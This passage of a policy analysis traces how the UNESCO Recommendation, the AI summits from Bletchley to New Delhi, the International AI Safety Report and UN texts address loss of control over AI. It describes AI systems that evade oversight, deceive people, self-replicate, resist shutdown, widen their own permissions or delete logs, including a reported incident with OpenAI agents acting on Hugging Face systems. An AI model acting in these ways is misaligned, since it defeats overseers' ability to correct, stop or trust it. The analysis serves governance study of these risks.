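Most duties in the Recommendation fall on member states and are worded with "should". Russia also secured the words "on a voluntary basis" in the clause that asks member states to apply it, though several other governments thought this was already obvious. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) used the word "voluntary" in its opening sentence and noted that UNESCO's members include countries known to practise the kind of surveillance the Recommendation rejects.

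Paragraph 51 contains the most concrete duty on developers, who should test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market, "including in real-world conditions if needed". This could cover a test of whether a model resists shutdown, but only if someone had first classified the model as a risk to human rights. However, if a system might escape its operators' control, testing it in real-world conditions could let it do so.

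Under the Recommendation, states mainly do the checking themselves, with help from UNESCO. Governments should also provide for external review when public authorities assess the effects of an AI system. Earlier drafts went further. In May 2020 the experts suggested certifying AI systems as regulators certify medical devices. In September they wanted "authorized parties in each country" to validate the certification scheme and UNESCO to publish an index comparing countries. By June 2021 the text still included certification as an option, but no longer included the validators, the index or a proposal for an international legal framework.

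The Recommendation has no general override clause. The nearest provision is in paragraph 38, under which a person affected by a decision, such as someone whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly stopped, should be able to appeal to a staff member who can review and correct it. This remedy covers single decisions and does not require that anyone be able to switch the system off.

### Eleven policy areas and two tools

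Most of the Recommendation is advice to governments in eleven areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international co-operation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health.

The Recommendation calls on governments to set aside public money for schemes that support women and girls in the digital economy. It also advises them to examine how voice assistants and automated translation affect endangered languages, measure the carbon footprint of AI systems, teach AI ethics at every level of education, and retrain workers whose jobs are at risk. Humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, according to the text. Gender and culture have seven paragraphs each. Safety and security have one paragraph among the principles and another in the chapter on governance.

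The member states also asked UNESCO to develop two tools for putting the text into practice, and it launched both in Prague in December 2022.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire about a country. An independent consultant or research organisation completes it with a national team, which leads to a country report that recommends improvements. UNESCO says the questionnaire is not meant to rank countries. The questions cover five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The opening questions on national strategy include whether a diverse team wrote the strategy, whether it refers to human rights, and whether it requires impact assessments before deployment in certain fields. Other headings include data protection, procurement, online safety, the environment, labour markets and computing capabilities.

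Loss of control does not appear in those opening questions or in any of the questionnaire's headings, partly because the tool examines a country's institutions rather than particular AI systems. It could still have included questions about whether a regulator has the power to halt a dangerous system, or whether anyone in government can test one. The methodology remains in use, for example in UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), so its headings still affect which weaknesses governments hear about.

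The other tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment*, deals with individual systems. UNESCO described it in an early flyer as a tool for AI developers to adjust their algorithms, but the finished version is mainly for officials who buy AI systems for the state. One part covers the project, the team behind it and its plans for consulting those affected. The other goes through the Recommendation's principles and, for each, covers the procedural safeguards and the likely good and bad effects of buying and deploying the system.

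None of those principles is about loss of control, so the part organised by principle has no section on it. An official could raise it there under safety and security or human oversight. The change of audience matters more than the headings, because a procurement officer usually sees a system only after the developer has trained it. The officer can refuse to buy the system or demand evidence from the seller, but an accident during training or internal testing, like the one at OpenAI, would happen before the assessment began.

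### Whether the text covers the risk implicitly

A government lawyer could cite several provisions of the Recommendation against an uncontrollable AI system. Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control only in limited contexts, which excludes a system that nobody can stop. A human must make the final decision where the consequences are irreversible, as a permanent loss of control would be. Any possible harm calls for a risk assessment, starting at the research stage. Under paragraph 14, no human being or community should be "harmed or subordinated" at any point in a system's life.

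Paragraph 86 may be the strongest support. It calls for evidence that an AI application "will have the intended effect", or that its safeguards justify using it. Without such evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured"; the Recommendation usually says "should" and rarely "must". The paragraph is in the environment chapter and opens with AI's energy use, but its wording on evidence is general. If it applied to all AI, developers would have to show that a system does what people intend before anyone used it, and misaligned systems would by definition fail that test.

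The general wording is also defensible. AI agents that could work unsupervised for hours did not exist in 2021, so a list of dangers drawn up then would probably look dated now. UNESCO chose not to give AI a single fixed definition for the same reason. Its broad description of AI also avoids a mistake in the OECD's 2019 definition, which assumes that a system pursues the objectives people gave it.

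These clauses work only if somebody has already recognised the danger. Paragraph 26 applies to decisions "understood" to be irreversible. An agent may widen its own permissions in one step and delete a log in another, and nobody would think of either as a grave decision that needs a human. Even when the clause applies, it settles only who should decide and does not cover a system that acts without waiting for a human decision.

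The oversight principle has the usual gap of such clauses, since a company can be fully answerable for a system it no longer controls. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, it was clear which company had been running the agents. Paragraph 86 is more demanding, but if a regulator relied on it outside environmental matters, the first company affected would probably challenge this.

The experts replaced the sentence containing the words "catastrophic harms" with a broader duty, which would normally include the narrower one, so the deletion does not settle whether the adopted text covers such harms. The better argument against implicit coverage is the contrast with the rest of the document. Where the drafters wanted governments to act on a risk, as with gender bias or the loss of languages, they described it and listed measures against it. A government that already worries about loss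 of control can find support in the Recommendation, but neither the text nor the headings of the readiness questionnaire would prompt a government to consider the risk for the first time.

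## 2023–2026: the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The OECD principles of 2019 and the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021 did not explicitly address people losing control of an AI system. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that did. The wording on control became much more precise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Governments left it out of the main statement at the Paris summit nine months later and did not restore it in New Delhi.

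### Why the United Kingdom called a summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023. A week earlier, hundreds of AI experts had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In May, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima. The government also wanted to promote Britain. In its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it advertised the size of the British AI industry and argued that leaving the EU let the country act faster.

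Sunak (2023) made the fullest argument for the Bletchley summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, six days before it opened. He warned that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He acknowledged that some experts thought this would never happen, and said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act, because the consequences would be very serious and the companies building the technology were themselves warning about it. He added that only those companies were testing their models for safety, while they were also competing to build the best models first.

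Sunak did not want new laws yet. He asked how anyone could write sensible ones for something "we don't yet fully understand", and proposed an expert report and an international statement on the risks. The UK, as host, never sought binding duties, so their absence from the declaration is not evidence that other countries blocked them.

A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing it, explained its timing to MPs. He said he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, transcript, 2023). Neither governments nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

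The organisers focused on two risks, misuse and loss of control. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined loss of control as risks from advanced systems that people would "seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". This definition describes what people hope for from such systems but omits what might go wrong. The same document described misinformation, bias and mass automation as "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe.

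### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published on the summit's first day, addresses control in its fourth paragraph. The countries recognised that substantial risks may arise from misuse of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The Bletchley Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The word "unintended" separates these issues from misuse, so the harm need not be deliberate. "Alignment with human intent" points to misalignment, although the declaration does not use that word. However, "issues of control" is vague enough to cover anything from a chatbot that ignores its instructions to an agent that resists shutdown. The sentence is also hedged twice, since the risks "may" arise from "potential"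 misuse or issues of control.

The declaration does not describe how people might lose control of AI. It comes closest when it says the risks arise partly because the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Its areas of special concern are cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, where the worry is mostly that people will misuse AI.

The 28 governments were much bolder about severity, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Three years earlier, UNESCO's drafters had removed a reference to catastrophic harms from their text.

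The Bletchley Declaration discusses rights before it turns to frontier AI. In the opening paragraph, the countries welcome earlier work to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms. The third paragraph lists human rights, fairness, accountability, "appropriate human oversight", bias and privacy among the issues that need attention, and adds that "all of these issues are critically important". Human oversight is therefore grouped with rights and everyday uses of AI, while control appears in a separate paragraph on frontier AI. The declaration does not connect the two, for example by addressing whether human oversight would still work on a system with issues of control.

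The declaration's main achievement is its list of countries, which includes the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious beforehand, and that the organisers had to keep the text "relatively high-level".

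The Bletchley Declaration imposes no duties. The countries "resolve" to cooperate by building a shared scientific understanding and developing their own risk-based policies. They say developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourage them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, in particular to prevent "misuse and issues of control". Nobody is assigned to check whether they do. When an MP asked Clifford whether the declaration was binding, he answered that it was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations. EU legislators nevertheless later reused its phrase about alignment in the AI Act.

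### Off switches, pauses and tests

Discussions at Bletchley went well beyond the declaration, and one roundtable, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, was entirely about loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the chairs, participants thought that current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. They did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control. But they saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, and suggested that restricting some development, or even pausing it, might be suitable in the near term.

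Their reasons for calm quickly became outdated. By 2026, AI agents were working for hours without prompting, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had taken real actions against another company's systems.

At another roundtable, on the role of scientists, participants wanted "non-removable off switches". On the second day, some suggested that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off switch. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), others proposed that governments might presume models dangerous until developers proved them safe, or might limit how often a machine could fail or surprise its users. The declaration includes none of these proposals, though any of them would have specified who must do what far more clearly than it does. The UK published the summaries as chair of the meeting, so they record ideas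 raised there and commit no government to them.

The nearest thing to an independent check came from a smaller meeting on the second day, where nine AI developers agreed with the G7 countries, South Korea, Singapore and Australia that governments could test the next generation of models before release. The organisers did not invite China to this session. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, and attributed the decision to Chinese AI companies not serving customers outside China and Western ones not serving customers inside it. The testing was voluntary, and he conceded that the parties could in theory withdraw the next day.

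He also told MPs that the security testing was "really" about misuse, such as whether a model could help plan a biological attack. According to the chair's summary, the UK's new AI Safety Institute would also look at loss of control. Both risks were on the summit's agenda, but the arrangements for misuse were more definite.

### The complaint about present harms

On 30 October, before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, wrote to Sunak to criticise its agenda. They objected to what they called a "closed door event" that dwelt on speculation about remote risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). AI was already harming millions of people, they argued, as algorithms dismissed workers and profiled loan applicants by postcode, while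 the companies behind frontier AI were helping to shape the rules for it.

Some civil society participants in the summit agreed. They signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the digital-rights organisation CDT, which urged governments to prioritise regulating "well-established harms". Participants in the roundtable on AI in society borrowed the language of existential risk, describing frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Academics were divided, judging by the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the roundtables showed how badly the UK needed AI regulation, while a colleague called the summit "a good start" despite considering hype about killer robots harmful.

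The signatories of the open letter also argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. This is partly right, since a regulator with the power to inspect and halt a biased benefits system could use the same power on a dangerous AI agent. But it would need different tests, because an audit for bias does not reveal whether a model behaves differently when it is not being monitored.

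In reply, at the same parliamentary hearing, Clifford rejected the division into long-term and short-term risks because the next models were only a year away. He pointed out that one of the roundtables was about bias and social harms, and opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for AI policy, added that the split between groups worried about present risks and companies worried about existential ones was "massively oversold".

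These answers are hard to reconcile with the organisers' introduction, which had assigned bias to other bodies. They are more convincing on the text of the declaration, which covers rights and fairness before frontier AI, than on attendance. Mian pointed to the published list of civil society groups that had come, but the TUC had complained that unions lacked proper representation, and a varied guest list does not answer that complaint. Clifford acknowledged that countries still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues.

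### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders, ministers and companies each agreed a text, and the ministers' text has the clearest wording on loss of control of any in the summit series.

The Seoul leaders' declaration does not mention loss of control. Ten countries and the EU signed it, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it alongside the ministers' statement. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Safety, the only subject in the title of the first summit, thus became one of three. An annex on safety science set out how governments might cooperate by sharing information about models, exchanging tests and monitoring safety incidents.

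A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU went much further. In paragraph 1.4 they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

"Propensity" is the most useful word in the paragraph. The Bletchley text had mentioned only capabilities. A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Testers can check whether a model is capable of copying itself to another server by telling it to do so. Finding a propensity takes a different kind of test, such as asking the model only for a summary of the server's logs and seeing whether it copies itself anyway.

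The ministers also ranked loss of control alongside weapons of mass destruction as a severe risk. Paragraph 1.3 covers models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and 1.4 begins by recognising that "such severe risks" could also come from models that evade oversight. *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), an Associated Press report published in The Star, mentioned AI's "ability to dodge human control" in its first sentence.

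The ministers proposed a weaker response than their description of the risk called for. They accepted "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agents and asked for more evidence about these agents. The only safeguard they named was "the capacity for meaningful human oversight", which a deceptive model would undermine.

In the Australian government's copy, ministers recognised their "role" in setting up frameworks and promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without further protection, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, this plan has a deadline, but it still does not oblige anyone to stop anything.

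Brazil, China and Ireland were on the Bletchley list but not on the ministerial statement's, which added Mexico and New Zealand. Ireland's absence matters least, because the EU signed as a body. China's absence matters a great deal, because it left the most precise paragraph on loss of control without the support of one of the two leading AI powers. The list alone does not show whether China objected to that paragraph, something else in the statement or the format of the meeting.

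A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign the third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with 15 other developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks, to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the summit in France.

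A promise not to build or release a model is much more definite than anything the governments accepted. But each company sets its own thresholds and chooses which severe risks they cover, and it need not include loss of control. The leaders' declaration only "notes" the commitments, so a company that broke them would face criticism but no penalty.

### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The copy of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as supporters. The countries again include China, Brazil and Ireland. The statement omits the earlier references to control, misalignment, evading oversight and catastrophe.

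| Text | Wording on control | Worst harm named | What governments would do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared research; national policies based on risk |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | None | None | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | "severe risks" | Proposals for risk thresholds |
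| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | None | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | None | Voluntary sharing of tools, skills and access to AI |

The Paris statement still uses the word "safe", but as one item in lists such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risk they promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity". The statement omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before the summit.

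Access to AI for poorer countries, market concentration, work, energy use and linguistic diversity take their place. Critics who wanted attention to present harms had raised several of these in 2023. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended the Paris summit, wrote that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" there too. He made the observation in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, and described the summit's main message as investment and speed. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI. The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were discussed at hastily organised events in hotels around the city.

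The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, as did some other countries that had taken part at Bletchley. The British government told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that it agreed with much of the statement but objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement.

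The British explanation is at least compatible with concern about loss of control. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But the government's public complaint was about national security, a much broader issue, and it never said it wanted the Bletchley or Seoul wording back.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Many observers guessed that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

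Ó hÉigeartaigh also relays a report in *The Times* that the Americans wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The published statement refers several times to the environment and the UN, but not to existential risk. If *The Times* was right, the statement met one of the three American requests, and the United States still did not sign. This does not show that American pressure removed the control language. A leaked draft was already circulating that morning, and Ó hÉigeartaigh says it made only the slightest allusion to Bletchley's aims. France had also changed the summit's theme well before then.

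### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Around 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and the United Kingdom. Its seven themes include skills, access to computing power, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. Another theme is secure and trusted AI, under which the countries support technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not mention loss of control, or the evasion and deception that the ministers in Seoul had described.

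The companies' promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul they had promised not to build or release models whose risks they could not reduce. In New Delhi a group of developers promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both commitments are sensible, and testing in more languages could reveal safeguards that work only in English, but neither addresses whether people can stop an AI system.

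Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against trying to restore Bletchley's aims in India. He thought a summit covering extreme risk, inclusion and economic growth together would produce diluted results on all three, and that frontier safety needed its own, narrower meetings with technical experts. But fewer governments would hear the case for frontier safety at such meetings. Many of those that endorsed the New Delhi text had not been at Bletchley or Seoul, and so had never endorsed a summit text that mentioned loss of control.

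### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley backed a report on the state of the science, which kept loss-of-control risk under discussion throughout the summits. The UK's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report. Sunak modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments.

Governments nominate the members of an expert advisory panel. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers had asked each of the 28 countries for names and did not want people with big commercial interests. The EU, the UN and the OECD later nominated advisers too. The panel comments on drafts, while Bengio and a team of researchers write the text and have the final say over it. Governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, but Bengio's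 team needs no such approval and makes no policy recommendations. Nominating an adviser therefore does not mean that a country accepts the report's content on loss of control.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report was ready for the Seoul summit, where ministers welcomed it as a source of shared evidence. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It distinguished between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because they trust it too much, its decisions are too complicated to follow, or competitors are moving faster. In active loss of control, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine control, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown.

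Active loss of control would require a system to have certain capabilities and use them against its overseers. The capabilities listed include deception, situational awareness, long-term planning and self-replication. A system might use them this way because it was misaligned or because somebody had told it to. This account is more developed than any in the four summits' texts, although the Seoul ministers' paragraph follows the same outline.

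The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time could not cause loss of control, but experts disagreed about the years ahead. Some found active loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted action because of the potential harm. The edition did not combine these views into a single forecast. It presented the lack of evidence as a dilemma for governments, which might act too early on a danger that never comes or too late on one that does. According to RUSI's commentary, discussion of this edition at the Paris summit took place in a back room.

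The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Bengio and colleagues still saw no immediate risk, but they found that systems had become better at working without supervision, one of the abilities a system would need to escape human control. The experts remained divided over how likely loss of control is. They disagreed about how capable future systems will become, whether those systems will tend to act against their overseers, and how much freedom companies will give them once deployed.

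## 2023–2024: the UN advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Most countries had no part in the early AI summits. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the expert AI Advisory Body appointed by the UN Secretary-General, compares seven international initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

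In 2024 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, adopted two resolutions on non-military AI. That year, world leaders also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology. None of the three texts mentions loss of control, although the Secretary-General's experts raised it in both of their reports.

### The advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit. According to *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body drew more than 2,000 nominations, and its 39 members came from 33 countries. They worked in government, business, universities and civil society, and served as individuals.

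The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then the Spanish official in charge of AI policy, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was also a member. The members had previously approached loss-of-control risk in very different ways. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent years funding research on existential risk from AI. Virginia Dignum had reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group over its passage on long-term risks. Both reports carry a note that they represent a majority consensus and that no member has to endorse every point.

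The body was to analyse and recommend options for governing AI internationally. Under its terms of reference, a first report was due by the end of 2023 and a second by the end of August 2024. The second could include detailed recommendations on "a new international agency" for AI. Members also had to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of states and industry.

### Loss of control in the two reports

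The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), which the body's experts wrote in under two months, refers to loss of control twice. The first reference comes at the end of a paragraph on "larger safety issues", after autonomous weapons and police use of face recognition. The experts noted concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", which might threaten humanity's existence, and added in brackets that people disagreed about whether and how to assess such threats. Later, in a passage on monitoring and emergency response, they wrote that they could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control".

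Neither passage explains how an AI system might escape, but the interim report does contain a possible remedy. Its table of tasks for international institutions lists "off-switches" under emergency response, and the members thought these would take 36 months to set up. They did not specify whose systems the switches would turn off or who would operate them. Participants at Bletchley had asked for something similar seven weeks earlier, but governments had left it out of their declaration.

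The advisory body called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" because the technology and its uses change too fast. Instead, it sorted risks by who or what could be harmed. The final version has four groups: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Predictive policing, for example, is under individuals, as a threat to the presumption of innocence. The members wanted policymakers to ask what the risk was, who was at risk and where, and who should be accountable. This works well for many harms, including those to children, where a box leads to specific advice on impact assessments and privacy.

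Classifying risks by victim works badly for loss of control, which has no entry in either version of the classification. The nearest entries are "loss of human autonomy", which concerns a person's freedom to make decisions, and the stability of critical infrastructure. Suppose a city loses its electricity. Hackers may have attacked the grid, a forecasting model may have failed, or an AI agent may have worked around its operators' instructions. The classification groups these cases together because they harm the same people, but preventing them would take different measures. It is also less useful when the possible victims include everyone.

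In the final report, the members moved the phrase "uncontrollable or uncontainable" from the discussion of risks to a closing section on whether the world needs an international AI agency. They suggested that governments might consider one if there were a prospect of somebody developing such systems. Other possible triggers were signs of superintelligence and the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state.

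The advisory body's members did not recommend a new agency. They had found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation, and concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one with monitoring and enforcement powers. But they acknowledged that governments might act too late if they waited for a threat to appear, so they proposed that a scientific panel watch for signs of danger.

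That is a reasonable first step, but the condition for going further is vague. In 2024 a worried government could already have argued that uncontrollable AI was a prospect, while a sceptical government, which would also have a say in the decision, could go on denying it for years.

The advisory body's consultations may have contributed to the thin treatment of loss-of-control risk. The body held expert sessions on subjects including education, health, gender and faith, with two on agriculture and three on peace and security. No session title mentioned loss of control or AI safety, though the subject could have come up in the peace and security sessions or in one on open-source AI.

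### The survey of experts

The clearest evidence on loss of control in the final report's chapter on risks comes from a survey. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran it for the advisory body from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries responded. The office first invited people from its own contacts and the advisory body's, then added others from less represented regions, partly on the recommendation of early respondents. It did not publish the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate the response rate.

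The survey listed 14 kinds of harm. For each one, respondents rated their concern that it would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". The scale ran from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned).

| Harm (selected) | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
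| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Harm to workers, such as unemployment | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The category "unintended autonomous actions", which excluded autonomous weapons, had two examples: loss of human control over autonomous agents, and deceptive or manipulative behaviour by agents. Only 16% of respondents were very concerned about this category, and 14% were not concerned at all.

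The UN AI Advisory Body also compared nationals of the UN's Western group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, with everyone else. Western respondents rated their concern about unintended autonomous actions at 2.95 out of 5 on average, while the others rated it at 3.28, one of the largest gaps in the survey. This is some evidence against the idea that only rich countries worry about loss of control. But respondents from outside the West were more concerned about nearly everything, and they still ranked this harm second from the bottom.

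The survey is decent evidence of what people in the UN's networks worried about in May 2024. The sample was almost evenly split between Western and other nationalities, which is unusual for a survey of AI experts. But it was not random, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

The survey also cannot show how likely a loss of control is. "Concern" mixes the probability of a harm with its severity, so 42% of experts being concerned does not mean a 42% chance. The short period matters even more, because someone who expected a catastrophe in 2030 could have honestly answered "not concerned". The 18 months ended in November 2025, about half a year before the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face began, so the respondents who were not concerned may have been right about the period they were asked about.

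Risk rankings can change with the question asked. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on the probability of catastrophic outcomes over five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives 21.5% for a category covering deception, weapons development, cyber offences and misalignment, and 12.8% for false or misleading information, which is close to the top concern in the UN survey. The comparison is rough because much of the first category is misuse, and two years of AI progress separate the surveys.

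Answers to an open-ended question in a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers give some support to the UN's ranking. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threat was not the researchers' main worry.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, proposed by the United States, on 21 March 2024. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that it passed without a vote and had more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution addresses "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It does not use the wording on "issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States had endorsed less than five months earlier.

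The resolution comes closest to treating AI itself as a source of harm where it warns that systems built or used without proper safeguards could cause accidents. It does not describe the accidents or how severe they could be. Most of the harms it names are social, such as discrimination and wider inequality. It encourages governments to promote testing before deployment. This could include testing whether a model resists shutdown, but the text does not suggest such tests. Human oversight appears mainly as a way to review automated decisions that affect people.

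The firmest clause in 78/265 calls on states and others not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A government could apply this to an uncontrollable system, since one that might seriously injure people would threaten their rights. But the clause assumes the user can stop the system. The resolution also assigns no one to check whether states comply.

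China proposed the other resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports more than 140 co-sponsors, and the UN's record shows that the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July. The resolution aims to close the "AI divide" between countries through shared knowledge, funding and training, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

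Resolution 78/311 does not specify the source, mechanism or severity of harm from loss of control. It calls on states to help one another build capacity and on the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face. Capacity could matter for safety, since a government without computing power or trained staff cannot test a model. But the resolution's purpose is wider access to AI, and officials could fully implement it without considering whether people can stop an AI system.

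For many governments, missing out on AI was a more immediate problem than losing control of it, which helps explain the emphasis on development. The UN AI Advisory Body found that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country.

Both resolutions leave out military AI, which the General Assembly addressed separately in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (December 2024). Treating military AI separately makes agreement easier but fits general-purpose models poorly. The advisory body observed that regulators can easily separate civilian from military uses in aviation, but not in AI. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army, and a tendency to evade oversight would be a problem in both uses.

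### The Global Digital Compact

Heads of state and government adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The first four of the Compact's five objectives concern digital divides, the digital economy, a safe and open online space, and data; the fifth concerns AI governance. Provisions on military AI are elsewhere in the Pact.

In the Global Digital Compact, governments recognised that AI carries risks and committed to encouraging transparency, accountability and human oversight. The Compact does not name AI systems themselves as a source of harm, describe how oversight could fail, or refer to catastrophic outcomes. It does not require developers to test models for dangerous behaviour or to withhold models that show it, and it does not provide for inspections of models.

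In the Compact, governments made two commitments relevant to loss of control. They agreed to create an independent scientific panel, with members from all regions, to assess AI's effects, risks and opportunities. They also agreed to start a global dialogue on AI governance among governments, companies and others, alongside existing UN meetings. The panel's mandate to assess risks is broad enough to include loss of control, and the panel later used it to address that risk.

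Only months before, the US government had opposed a panel, calling proposals for new panels, funds and mechanisms "premature" in its official feedback on the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report. It argued that the UN's climate panel had succeeded because climate scientists already agreed on a good deal, whereas AI researchers were deeply divided even about what counted as evidence. It said a UN panel on AI would therefore reflect the intuitions of whichever experts it included.

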